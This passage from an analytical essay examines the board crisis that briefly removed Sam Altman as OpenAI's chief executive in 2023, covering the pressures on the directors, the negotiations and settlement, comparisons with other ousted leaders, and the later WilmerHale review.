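By Saturday morning Brockman had published a detailed account of the firing on behalf of himself and Altman. He wrote that Sutskever had texted him at 12:19 on Friday and sent a video link at 12:23, and that he then learned he was off the board. He said he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). The directors had published only their brief statement, so reporters describing the firing had to rely heavily on Brockman's account.

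Conway called the firing "a Board coup that we have not seen the likes of since 1985", when Apple pushed out Steve Jobs. Fortune (2023) built an article around the comparison, which flattered Altman because Jobs later returned and made Apple enormously successful.

Chesky and Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, also publicly supported Altman. Both had built their companies with the help of Y Combinator, which Altman used to run. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for bad behaviour, but two of its most successful founders evidently still thought well of him.

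OpenAI's own managers also helped Altman, perhaps without meaning to take sides. On Saturday Lightcap told staff in a memo, which soon leaked, that the board had not fired Altman for "malfeasance". This was consistent with the directors' statement, in which they accused him of a lack of candour rather than a financial or legal offence. But employees who had heard no other explanation could easily take the memo to mean that he had done nothing seriously wrong.

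Bad press could not remove a director. It mattered because employees were reading it while they decided whether to support the board.

### The first resignations

Brockman resigned on Friday, and three senior researchers followed him that day: Aleksander Mądry, Szymon Sidor and Pachocki, the director of research. Mądry led a team that assessed the risks of advanced AI, so not everyone who worked on safety sided with the board.

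Loyalty to Altman is hard to separate from other motives here. Brockman had just lost his own board seat, and the researchers may have been protesting on Brockman's behalf as much as Altman's.

Pachocki may also have had a more personal reason. In October Altman had promoted a researcher to the same level as Sutskever, who took it as a slight and told several directors that he might quit, according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Star-Advertiser. The researcher was very probably Pachocki, since Sutskever's memo describes Altman setting the two against each other. If so, Pachocki owed his promotion to Altman and could expect to be less comfortable in a lab where Sutskever had won. The Times attributed the account of Sutskever's threat to two unnamed people, so it is less certain than the resignations.

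The resignations probably put more pressure on Sutskever than on the other directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, because only he had worked every day with the people who resigned.

### The investors

The Information reported that two OpenAI investors, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, were trying to get Altman reinstated, and Bloomberg News reported the same of another investor, Thrive, and of Microsoft. Most of this lobbying took place in private, and reporters heard about it from unnamed sources. Investors also had good reason to tell reporters that Altman's return was likely, since saying so could help make it happen.

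The investors had no vote on the nonprofit board, so they had to influence it in other ways. Some considered suing the directors, according to the title of a 2023 report by Tong and colleagues listed in a bibliography by the writer gwern. Their case would have been weak because they had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of profit. Even so, the three outside directors, who had other jobs, would have wanted to avoid a lawsuit from some of the richest firms in Silicon Valley.

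The investors also drew up a list of possible new directors, which reportedly included Bret Taylor. This may have been their most useful contribution, because only the directors could elect their successors, and they could not hand over control properly until someone found people willing to serve. By Sunday, Fortune (2023) had relayed a Bloomberg report that Taylor was due to join a new board. The staff asked for him in their letter the next day, and he later became chair. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chesky was also under consideration for a seat.

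All three firms stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed, whoever was running it, so their lobbying is poor evidence of personal loyalty. They needed Altman in particular mainly because they thought the staff would follow him. Thrive had not yet paid for the employees' units, so it could have used the crisis to walk away or demand a lower price. Instead it kept preparing to buy and worked for Altman's return. That might reflect a good relationship with him, but Thrive also had an existing stake to protect.

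### The executives turn on the board

Apart from Murati, the executives learned about the firing only after it had happened. They soon gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to quit together otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from Hagey's book. The directors did not resign, and the executives stayed. Later that weekend, another deadline for the directors to resign passed without a deal. The directors therefore had some reason to doubt such threats, at least until Microsoft offered everyone a job.

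Sutskever testified that at one of the meetings, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied to the effect that it would be consistent, though Sutskever thought she had said it more directly, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no. So the directors disagreed about how much damage to OpenAI they could justify, and Sutskever was already close to the executives' view.

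On Saturday night Kwon told staff that the company was optimistic about getting Altman, Brockman and others back. The directors' failure to question Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo before the firing is therefore easier to excuse, since he might well have told Altman that they were asking.

Bloomberg reported that by Sunday, Murati, Kwon and Lightcap were pressing for a new board. They had more influence than any outside friend of Altman's because they ran the company day to day. The directors could have dismissed them too, but that would have left almost nobody to manage OpenAI.

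### Murati

Murati mattered most, and she helped both sides. She had given Sutskever most of his evidence. When the directors told her on Thursday night that they would fire Altman, she let them name her interim chief executive. She doesn't appear to have warned him, since he testified that the news was a complete shock. Hagey writes, in the passage Reece quotes, that within days Murati was "leading her colleagues in a revolt against the board".

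The trial exhibits include Murati's texts with Altman from that Sunday. Field, who reported on the exhibits for The Verge, counted 78 texts between them over 14 hours. Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a new arrangement that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on. He later asked whether the talks were going in a good or bad direction, because Nadella and others were anxious. She answered that it was "very bad".

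He wanted to take part in the directors' discussion himself, but she told him they would not have him there. He offered to "just walk away if that helps". She told him the directors wanted a new chief executive that night and identified Shear as "rando twitch guy". She also said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

Field dates this part of the conversation to about 2:30 on Monday morning, but that can't be San Francisco time, because Murati was writing before Altman knew who the new chief executive would be, and the board had announced Shear's appointment by Sunday night. If the exhibit uses Greenwich time, 2:30 on Monday would be 6:30 on Sunday evening in San Francisco, which fits much better. It would also mean that the directors had explained their reasons to her by Sunday evening.

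The texts show that Altman was much better informed than the directors, who had nobody in his camp keeping them informed. Their own interim chief executive was telling him what they were saying while they were still meeting, and Altman was keeping Nadella up to date.

Murati had also rehired Altman, and she told him that D'Angelo knew. Under the bylaws, only the board could choose the chief executive, so she could at most have made him an employee again. The directors would then have had to accept that or fire him a second time. They replaced her with Shear instead.

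Altman also asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employee letter. She thought it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep Altman's "hand" off AGI. His question shows that he knew about the letter before the directors received it and had at least some say in when to send it, but not that he wrote it or pressed anyone to sign.

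She signed the letter first anyway. Early on Monday she texted Scott at Microsoft that they were "close to having the board resign", explaining that Sutskever had signed "our petition". Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the whole team. She was worried about losing researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk).

### "She was the wind"

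Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing. She said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own concerns had influenced the directors.

Murati was "passive" only in that she did very little to defend the board's decision. She worked hard to reverse it, though Toner may not have known how hard at the time, since she could not see the texts.

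Murati testified that she supported Altman's return because OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly, and that she had always been clear about what she needed to do. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises Bloomberg's report of that event.

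Both women have reasons to tell the story this way. Toner can shift some of the blame for a badly prepared firing onto Murati, and Murati can present her change of sides as a rescue. Murati now runs a rival company, though, so she has little reason to exaggerate how much OpenAI needed Altman.

Her explanation also fits what she said before the firing. She had complained about how Altman managed people but wanted him to stay, so she didn't have to change her mind to want him back. It is harder to explain why she accepted his job on Thursday night. She may have thought the decision was final, or she may not have had time to consider the consequences.

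Toner's remark exposes a weakness in Murati's defence. OpenAI was at risk of falling apart because people were threatening to leave, and Murati was encouraging the threat. If she had told the staff on Friday that she shared the directors' concerns, fewer people might have threatened to go. But Brockman and three senior researchers had already resigned by that night. Murati had never supported the firing, and she would have been risking the company on it without knowing whether the remaining staff would listen to her.

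### What would have happened without these relationships?

Many people would have objected to the firing even without personal ties to Altman. Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models, investors wanted to protect their stakes, and employees had units to sell and had received no explanation from the board. Any chief executive removed that abruptly, three weeks before a share sale closed, would probably have had support from some of these people.

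However, they might not have agreed on what to ask for. Investors could have settled for an experienced outsider, Microsoft for anyone who kept supplying it with models, and the executives for one of their own. Because Altman had close relationships with all of them, they could unite almost immediately in demanding his return. This made it much harder for the directors to weaken the opposition by satisfying one group, for example by keeping Murati as chief executive and giving Microsoft a seat on the board.

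Without his network, Altman's campaign would also have been slower. He was in touch with Nadella by Saturday morning, and by Sunday he had Chesky and Conway advising him, the executives negotiating for him and Murati reporting from inside the meetings. A chief executive with fewer contacts might have spent those two days looking for a lawyer. The directors could have used the time to explain themselves, and Shear might have started work before nearly every employee had signed a letter against the board.

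Press coverage would probably have been less favourable to Altman too. Reporters would still have written about a sudden firing at the company behind ChatGPT, but fewer famous people would have called it a coup, and nobody would have sent reporters damaging information about the directors.

Altman's friendships explain less about whether he could return at all. Murati had helped make the case against him, but she worked for his return because she thought the company would not survive without him.

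## Could the board have held out?

By Monday morning Murati and Sutskever had both turned against the firing, and nearly all the staff wanted the directors gone. But nobody could make them leave, because only directors could remove a director, and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still held three of the four votes.

The directors could keep Shear and accept that many employees would quit. They could also look for a chief executive the staff would follow, merge with another company, publish their evidence against Altman, or give up their seats in return for conditions. Between Friday and Tuesday they tried all of these except publishing the evidence.

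### The search for a new chief executive

At least three people reportedly turned the job down before Shear took it. The directors first approached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. After he refused, they asked Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*. Gizmodo also reported that Friedman and Wang declined. Both articles rely on other outlets' reporting. The approach to Amodei is better supported, because Sutskever and Toner have since testified that the board considered putting him in charge.

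Anyone who accepted the CEO job would have to lead a staff in revolt and answer to directors who might be gone within days. The directors had also started looking very late because they had counted on Murati to keep the company calm during a search, so they ended up approaching candidates over a weekend.

The directors probably chose Shear more because he was willing to take the job than because of his views on AI. Gizmodo thought they chose him because he feared advanced AI, and Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) reported that he had publicly supported a "slowdown", which may have appealed to them. But he was apparently their fourth choice at best, and neither Friedman nor Wang had a reputation for wanting to slow AI down.

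### Keeping Shear and letting people leave

Shear ran OpenAI from Sunday night to Tuesday night. *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement* (Taylor, 2023) lists his tenure as a day longer, perhaps because Taylor counted time before his appointment.

Emmett Shear, the new interim CEO, began by criticising the directors who had hired him, writing in a post that their handling of Altman's removal had "seriously damaged our trust", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI's New Interim CEO Says He Will Reform Leadership Team*. He promised an independent inquiry, which was a sensible way to buy time, but the staff were not receptive. Gizmodo reported that they greeted news of his appointment with an obscene emoji on Slack.

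Shear then reportedly threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. If that is right, the directors could not have kept Shear simply by holding firm. If he had resigned, OpenAI would have needed its fourth chief executive in under a week.

If they had satisfied him and he had stayed, OpenAI could still have lost much of its staff. It had about 400 employees in the spring of 2023, when it was already running ChatGPT, so losing half of its 770 employees would have returned it to roughly its size of six months earlier. But the people with the best offers would have left first, and these were mostly the researchers and managers OpenAI most needed. Axios noted that the chaos had also alarmed companies that relied on OpenAI's services, and they could start moving to a competitor at any time.

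The best argument for holding out is that the directors gave way before testing the staff's threat to leave. The staff had written only that they "may choose to resign", and some were bluffing. Thursday was Thanksgiving, so the directors could have waited until the following week to see who left. As long as few people had gone, the directors could still have brought Altman back.

Waiting a few more days would have been risky, though not obviously foolish, because departures could have sped up suddenly. Once a few dozen senior researchers had signed contracts with Microsoft, many others would have wanted to join them, and a later deal might not have brought them back.

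### The talks with Anthropic

The board approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and he declined both, according to two people briefed on the matter (Reuters, *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, 2023).

Sutskever remembered more enthusiasm from Anthropic. He testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call that weekend, probably on Saturday, and that the board then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. They expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify, and the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

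After the deposition came out, Toner wrote on social media that she had not made the call happen and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other board members had supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post but wrongly reports that Sutskever named her as the person who suggested the merger. He testified that he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact.

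In testimony played at the trial, Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). It is unclear whether she meant the merger or only hiring Amodei.

The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Sutskever hated the idea of a merger, so he could easily have mistaken a colleague's willingness to discuss it for support. Toner also had a reason to play down her interest. Just before asking Sutskever about the merger, OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about Toner's links to people close to Anthropic, as if she might have fired Altman to help a rival. D'Angelo or McCauley could settle the question, since both were on the call about the proposal.

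Microsoft could probably have blocked a full merger. The 2019 agreement had let it veto one. The 2023 voting terms are secret, but large investors commonly keep such a right. Nadella would have had good reason to use it, because Amazon and Google, Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing, had invested in Anthropic. Marketing AI Institute guesses that investor agreements were the "practical obstacles", which is plausible, but no witness has confirmed it.

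A veto over mergers would not have stopped the directors from hiring Amodei or giving board seats to people he trusted. They needed only their own votes and his agreement to do that.

Time was a bigger obstacle to a merger than Microsoft. Companies usually need months to negotiate a merger and get it past regulators, and the directors needed something that would persuade people to stay that week. Amodei might also have failed to persuade them. He had once wanted Brockman fired, so the researchers who had just resigned alongside Brockman were unlikely to come back for Amodei.

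### Publishing the evidence

The directors had more to publish than their two statements suggested. In a deposition that Heath excerpts, Toner described three episodes that she and her colleagues had dealt with directly:

- In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo should step down because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company had a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner said this clearly did not break the rule the board had agreed on. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had become a more active director.
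- Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's election campaign while still expecting him to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.
- The board was deadlocked over adding an AI safety expert. Toner said Altman had contributed significantly to this, and that he generally proposed people with a commercial background instead. McCauley confirmed in her own deposition that the deadlock had added to the directors' concerns.

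Toner and McCauley could have described all of this without exposing Murati. Together with the claim that Altman misquoted McCauley to get rid of Toner, it also amounts to a clearer charge than a lack of candour, namely that Altman kept trying to choose his own supervisors. The Hurd story was especially relevant on Monday because the staff's letter proposed Hurd as one of the two new lead directors. There is no sign that Hurd had done anything wrong.

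Altman would have had answers, since D'Angelo's business interests were a fair thing to ask about and the donation never happened. Altman's allies could also have pointed out that the directors had not looked at his or Brockman's personnel files, as Field and Lopatto report from the trial.

By Monday it was probably too late to win over the staff with a list of incidents. Hundreds had already signed the letter, and few people like to withdraw their names in front of their colleagues. Murati testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*), and a list would not have fixed that.

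Publishing detailed accusations against Altman would also have made it much harder to negotiate his return. VentureBeat wrote on the Sunday night that he reportedly wanted the directors to clear him of wrongdoing as well as resign, and they could hardly have cleared him just after accusing him.

The board would have done better to show the evidence to Shear than to the public. He was asking to see it, and as a newcomer he could have told the staff that he had read it and whether he found it convincing. That might have given the directors a few more days.

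### Could OpenAI's collapse have served its mission?

Toner reportedly told the executives that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. This is the only argument for holding out no matter the consequences. Sutskever rejected it, though he did not rule it out in every imaginable case. The two therefore seem to have agreed that the charity could in principle sacrifice the company, but disagreed about whether it should do so that weekend.

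The case for Toner's view is that the company was only a means to the charity's purpose. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. So its leaders had already imagined giving up the race for the sake of the mission.

There is also a practical argument for holding out. If directors will never risk the company, its chief executive can escape any discipline by threatening to take the staff away, so the right to fire him gives them very little power. Anyone who thought AI was advancing too fast might also have seen some benefit in disrupting one of the companies developing it fastest.

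The case against her depends on where the people and the technology would have gone. Most of the staff would probably have joined Microsoft, which already had a licence to GPT-4, and the rest could have gone to its competitors. No charity could dismiss the chief executive at any of these companies. The nonprofit board would have been left with little money, few people to develop its technology, and contracts it might not be able to honour.

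On these facts, Sutskever had the better argument, because the move would probably have delayed the researchers' work by only a few months, but the charity would have permanently lost its influence over them.

Toner's position was more reasonable if she expected the staff to scatter, or to go somewhere she trusted more. She may well have made the remark before Microsoft announced its offer, since the staff quoted her in a letter they sent only hours after the announcement. She later testified that the offer "changed the calculus", so she too thought the answer depended on where people would go.

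### What each side had without a deal

Each side's bargaining position depended on its no-deal outcome, meaning what it would be left with if the talks failed.

| Side | No-deal outcome | Why a deal was better |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Control of a charity with little money and a company with few staff | They would keep some say over who supervised the team |
| Altman | A lab inside Microsoft, with much of his team | He wanted OpenAI back |
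| Staff | Jobs at Microsoft, but no contract yet | Their units would keep their value |
| Microsoft | Much of the team, for perhaps $25 billion, plus its existing licence | It would avoid the cost, the delay and trouble with regulators |
| Other investors | Stakes in a company without its researchers | They would keep most of their money |

Everyone preferred some kind of deal, but Altman and Microsoft could do without one far more easily than the directors could. Nadella made this clear in public. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that he was "open to both options", with the staff either staying at OpenAI or coming to Microsoft. He also said that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Lopatto explains that he meant its computers, its products such as Copilot, and its access to OpenAI's models. At the trial Nadella said he had been reassuring people who feared that everything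 would crumble if OpenAI disappeared, but the directors could also tell from the remark that he could manage without them.

Toner's remark similarly signaled that the board was willing to let the company die, and Murati, at least, believed it. But that threat could only work on people who would suffer if it were carried out. Microsoft had just promised the staff jobs, so the main effect was probably to anger them.

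The directors' seats gave them their strongest leverage. Their formal authority was no longer enough to run OpenAI, but Altman could not properly return without their votes. A lawsuit to force them out would have taken months, and nobody on Altman's side could wait that long.

*Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reports that on Sunday the talks were stuck on Altman's role and the makeup of the board. Fortune relayed a report that someone from Microsoft would join a new board. Under the deal the directors accepted on Tuesday, D'Angelo kept his seat and Altman did not get his back. Two more days of resistance may therefore have won the directors something, even though their position had become much weaker. This is hard to be sure of, because Altman may never have expected to get everything he asked for on Sunday.

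Conditions like these also made it easier to give in. In the earlier made-up example, a director gives 100 points to keeping both the firing and the staff, 40 to Altman's return, and −50 to a mass move to Microsoft. The director should stand firm only if the chance of a mass departure is below 40%. If the conditions raise the value of Altman's return to 60 points, the director should stand firm only if that chance is below about 27%. A director who put the risk at 30% would therefore have refused an unconditional return but accepted one with these conditions.

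### Taking away one cause at a time

Removing Microsoft's offer would probably have changed the most. The directors could have waited for the first resignations while Shear began his inquiry. Altman would still have been more likely than not to return, because his closest colleagues had quit before any offer existed. But his return might have taken weeks, and the directors could have asked for more. This judgement is fairly uncertain because it relies heavily on Toner's testimony about how much the offer mattered to her.

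Altman would very likely have returned even without the pending share sale, because the sale covered only a small part of what employees held. The revolt might have been much weaker if OpenAI had paid its staff only in salary, but that is a far bigger change than cancelling one sale.

**Altman's network** is the hardest of these pressures to imagine away, because it helped produce the others, including Microsoft's quick offer. Without the network, the staff and investors might still have forced the directors out but accepted a chief executive other than Altman, though nobody can say how likely that was.

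The pressures on the board overlapped, so each can look unnecessary if we imagine removing only that one. Without either the offer or the network, the directors would have had a good chance of surviving, because the angry employees would have had no obvious place to go and no agreed leader to demand.

### Other boards that fired a popular leader

OpenAI's structure was unusual, but the reversal was not unique. Ordinary companies have brought back ousted leaders too.

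| Company | Pressure on the board | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 1985 | Very little | Steve Jobs stayed away for more than a decade |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Walkouts, empty shelves and a customer boycott | Arthur T. Demoulas returned after about two months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Threats to quit, Microsoft's offer and investors | Altman returned in five days |
| Market Basket, 2025 | Objections from loyal executives | The board fired Demoulas after months of leave |
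| Nvidia, 2026 | The US president, the share price and a petition | Jensen Huang returned in 12 days |

Apple is the weakest comparison. Jobs was the chairman and ran the Macintosh division, but John Sculley was already chief executive, so the board did not need to find a successor. Only five employees left with Jobs to start a new company. Yale management researchers Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026) say in *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* that Apple welcomed Jobs back in 1997, after he had learned how to lead.

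Market Basket, a family-owned grocery chain in New England, is much closer to OpenAI. Arthur T. Demoulas's cousin and rival controlled the board that fired him in June 2014. Hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers then refused to deliver fresh food, and customers joined them by boycotting the stores, according to Boston 25 News. *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers* (Kochan, 2014) describes executives and store clerks protesting side by side at a company with 71 stores and 25,000 employees. The dispute ended when Demoulas and his siblings borrowed $1.6 billion to buy out the cousin's side of the family, WBUR (2025) reported.

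OpenAI's directors had no shares to sell, so nobody could buy them out. They could only trade their seats for promises about how others would run the company.

In the most recent case, Nvidia's Huang resigned under pressure on 11 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. On 17 November the chairman said the board did not intend to take him back, and the next day the chairman told employees that the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor". Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian write that the same directors voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang, before their own investigators had finished.

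President Trump had publicly urged the board to reinstate Huang, and took credit when it did. He said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Staff, investors and others in Silicon Valley had also signed a petition, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher on the news at $165.57, up from about $124, which was roughly half their October peak. One governance expert told CBS News that the reversal showed a "lack of courage" (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, 2026).

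Huang's firing at Nvidia weakens the theory that OpenAI's directors lost mainly because they explained themselves badly. Nvidia's board had a specific complaint, and Huang had admitted the affair, yet his firing lasted only a week longer than Altman's. A clear reason can still help. Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian cite two chief executives who did not get their jobs back. Hewlett-Packard pushed out Mark Hurd in 2010 over expense reports that hid a relationship with a contractor, and Boeing removed Harry Stonecipher in 2005 for an affair that broke its code of conduct.

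The reversals also all involved people outside the board's control who could hurt the company quickly and wanted one particular person back. Market Basket's drivers could leave the shelves empty, OpenAI's researchers could leave, and Nvidia's shareholders could sell. Trump also led the government that decides where Nvidia may export its chips. At Apple, nobody with comparable leverage was demanding Jobs back. This pattern comes from a handful of famous cases, and firings that last rarely attract as much attention, so it doesn't show how often boards give way.

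Market Basket is also some evidence of what would have happened at OpenAI without Microsoft's job offer. Its 25,000 employees won their revolt even though no rival grocer had promised to hire them all, but it took weeks of walkouts and lost sales.

Eleven years later, a different board removed Demoulas again. By then he owned 28% of the company and his three sisters owned 60%. Retail Brew (2025) reported that the board put him on paid leave in May 2025 and fired him in September. No revolt forced the board to take him back between those dates. It had also put two of his children on leave and pushed out executives who supported him. One of those executives told GBH (2025) that the board's allegations against Demoulas had given it a way to avoid a repeat of the public outrage of 2014. Because the sisters held a majority, no other shareholder could overrule them, and several of the people most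 likely to organise a protest were already gone when the board fired Demoulas.

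## What did each side get in the settlement and the review?

Altman got his job as chief executive back on Tuesday 21 November, but not everything else he had asked for. Neither he nor Brockman, who also returned to the company, got a seat on the board. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor as chair, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and it would commission an independent inquiry into the firing.

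OpenAI published more of the terms on 29 November, in messages from Altman and Taylor to the staff. Murati was chief technology officer again, and the three senior researchers who had quit on the first Friday had rejoined. Microsoft would have an observer on the board, who could attend meetings but not vote. Altman told the staff that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

| Side | What it wanted | What it got |
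|---|---|---|
| Altman | His job, the removal of every director who had fired him, and reportedly a statement clearing him | His job and the exit of three of the four, but no board seat and an inquiry instead of a statement |
| Staff | Altman and Brockman back, all the directors gone, and Taylor and Hurd as lead directors | Both men back and Taylor as chair, but D'Angelo stayed and Hurd got no seat |
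| Microsoft | A stable partner | An observer, where before it had nobody in the room |
| Departing directors | Some check on Altman after they left | D'Angelo's seat, the inquiry, and no seat for Altman or Brockman |

### What the departing directors secured

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their votes, the most important thing they had, and got an inquiry in return. The journalist Ronan Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the directors who had fired Altman demanded the inquiry as a condition of leaving.

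They also had a say in who replaced them. By Sunday 19 November they were vetting candidates, according to Fortune (2023), and under the bylaws only they could elect directors. Taylor and Summers later wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Sutskever voted with the others to reinstate Altman. He told the jury "it was a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

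The outgoing board made the appointments lawfully, just as it had lawfully fired Altman. Its members agreed under enormous pressure, but they bargained. On Tuesday morning Altman was still hoping for a board of five. GeekWire reported that Nadella texted him to ask whether the plan was still Summers, one other person "and you three". If "you three" included Altman, he gave up his own seat during the last day of talks.

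The departing directors could not enforce these terms once they had resigned. The new board could put Altman back on it whenever it liked, even if D'Angelo objected, because Taylor and Summers could outvote him. The departing directors also don't seem to have secured a promise that anyone would publish the results of the inquiry, or even write them down. They might have done better to keep one more seat until the inquiry was over, though Altman and the staff would have fought hard against that.

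### The texts about new directors

While the directors were vetting candidates, Altman was checking names with Microsoft. A version of his text thread with Nadella, Scott and Smith that shows many of the names became public when Nadella testified in May 2026, and GeekWire reviewed it.

Scott responded with a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a video game industry veteran, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where Gordon had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had objected to both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

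Nadella's suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox. Smith proposed Anne Sweeney, a former television executive who had served on Netflix's board, and Leslie Kilgore, Netflix's former marketing chief. Scott's longer list included a co-chair of Human Rights Watch and a former chief executive of LinkedIn.

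Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". That made sense for an investor who had just watched the company nearly collapse, but the charity's directors owed their duty to its mission, and safety was a large part of that mission.

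GeekWire described the texts as "something closer to a shadow veto" by a company with no seat on the board. There is a good case for that description, since Altman asked whether particular people would be acceptable and, when he had a final list, asked, "can you guys live with it?" Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board. Microsoft had a fair reason to keep its rivals' associates away from confidential technology, but Greene, as a former head of Google's cloud business, would have been unusually well qualified to judge whether OpenAI was getting a good deal from Microsoft.

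Nadella testified that he was only giving advice. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, according to GeekWire's trial report. The outcome gives his account some support, since none of the 13 or 14 possible directors Microsoft put forward joined the initial board, The American Bazaar reported. Summers joined despite Smith's objections, and Taylor was already the choice of the investors and the staff.

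Both descriptions are partly right, because Microsoft's opinions reached the directors mainly through Altman. Nadella could get Altman to stop proposing a candidate by objecting to them, but Nadella couldn't stop the directors from electing that person.

Whether that amounted to a veto depends on who first suggested Greene. If she was Altman's idea, he took advice and dropped it. But if D'Angelo or Toner proposed her and Altman refused because Microsoft objected, then Microsoft helped choose the charity's board. The published texts don't show who suggested her, though D'Angelo could probably say.

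The directors knew in general what Nadella wanted. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, McCauley recalled Nadella telling the directors that he wanted "to restore things to as they had been", and said they disagreed. They had already rejected this opinion from their largest investor once.

Desmond-Hellmann joined the board in March 2024, more than three months after Nadella suggested her. By then Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were choosing the directors. They had obvious reasons to want someone who had run one of the world's largest charities and sat on the board of Pfizer, so her election is weak evidence that Nadella was still influencing the choice.

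### What WilmerHale found

Taylor and Summers made up the committee that oversaw the inquiry. They interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Leaving D'Angelo off the committee made sense, since he had voted for the firing that the lawyers were examining.

WilmerHale finished three months later. According to the summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. They investigated the complaints people had brought to the old board and other issues the lawyers identified.

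Some of their conclusions supported the old directors:

- The statement of 17 November, in which the directors said Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately described their decision and their reasons.
- They acted within their "broad discretion" to fire him.
- They believed that firing him would ease OpenAI's internal management problems.

Others were critical:

- The directors rushed, and gave the most important people outside the board no warning.
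- They didn't conduct a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to answer their concerns.
- They did not foresee that firing him would destabilise the company.

WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board led to his firing, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The press made this sound like an acquittal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that the investigation had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have required the board to fire him, but the headline said only that it had cleared him.

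WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, meaning that the board didn't have to fire him. The directors had never needed to show that they had to, and WilmerHale agreed that they had acted within their rights. One board might reasonably fire someone for behaviour that another would tolerate, and WilmerHale's conclusion is consistent with either decision.

OpenAI also didn't say in the summary whether Altman had misled anyone. WilmerHale found that the November statement was accurate, but that finding is about what the directors believed. They could have lost trust in Altman whether or not he had been honest.

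### Was it a dispute about safety?

WilmerHale found that the board had not fired Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. Taylor told reporters that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust" and that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

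This fits what the directors have said. None of them has claimed that they fired Altman because a particular product was dangerous. Even the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo was more about Altman's honesty than the model.

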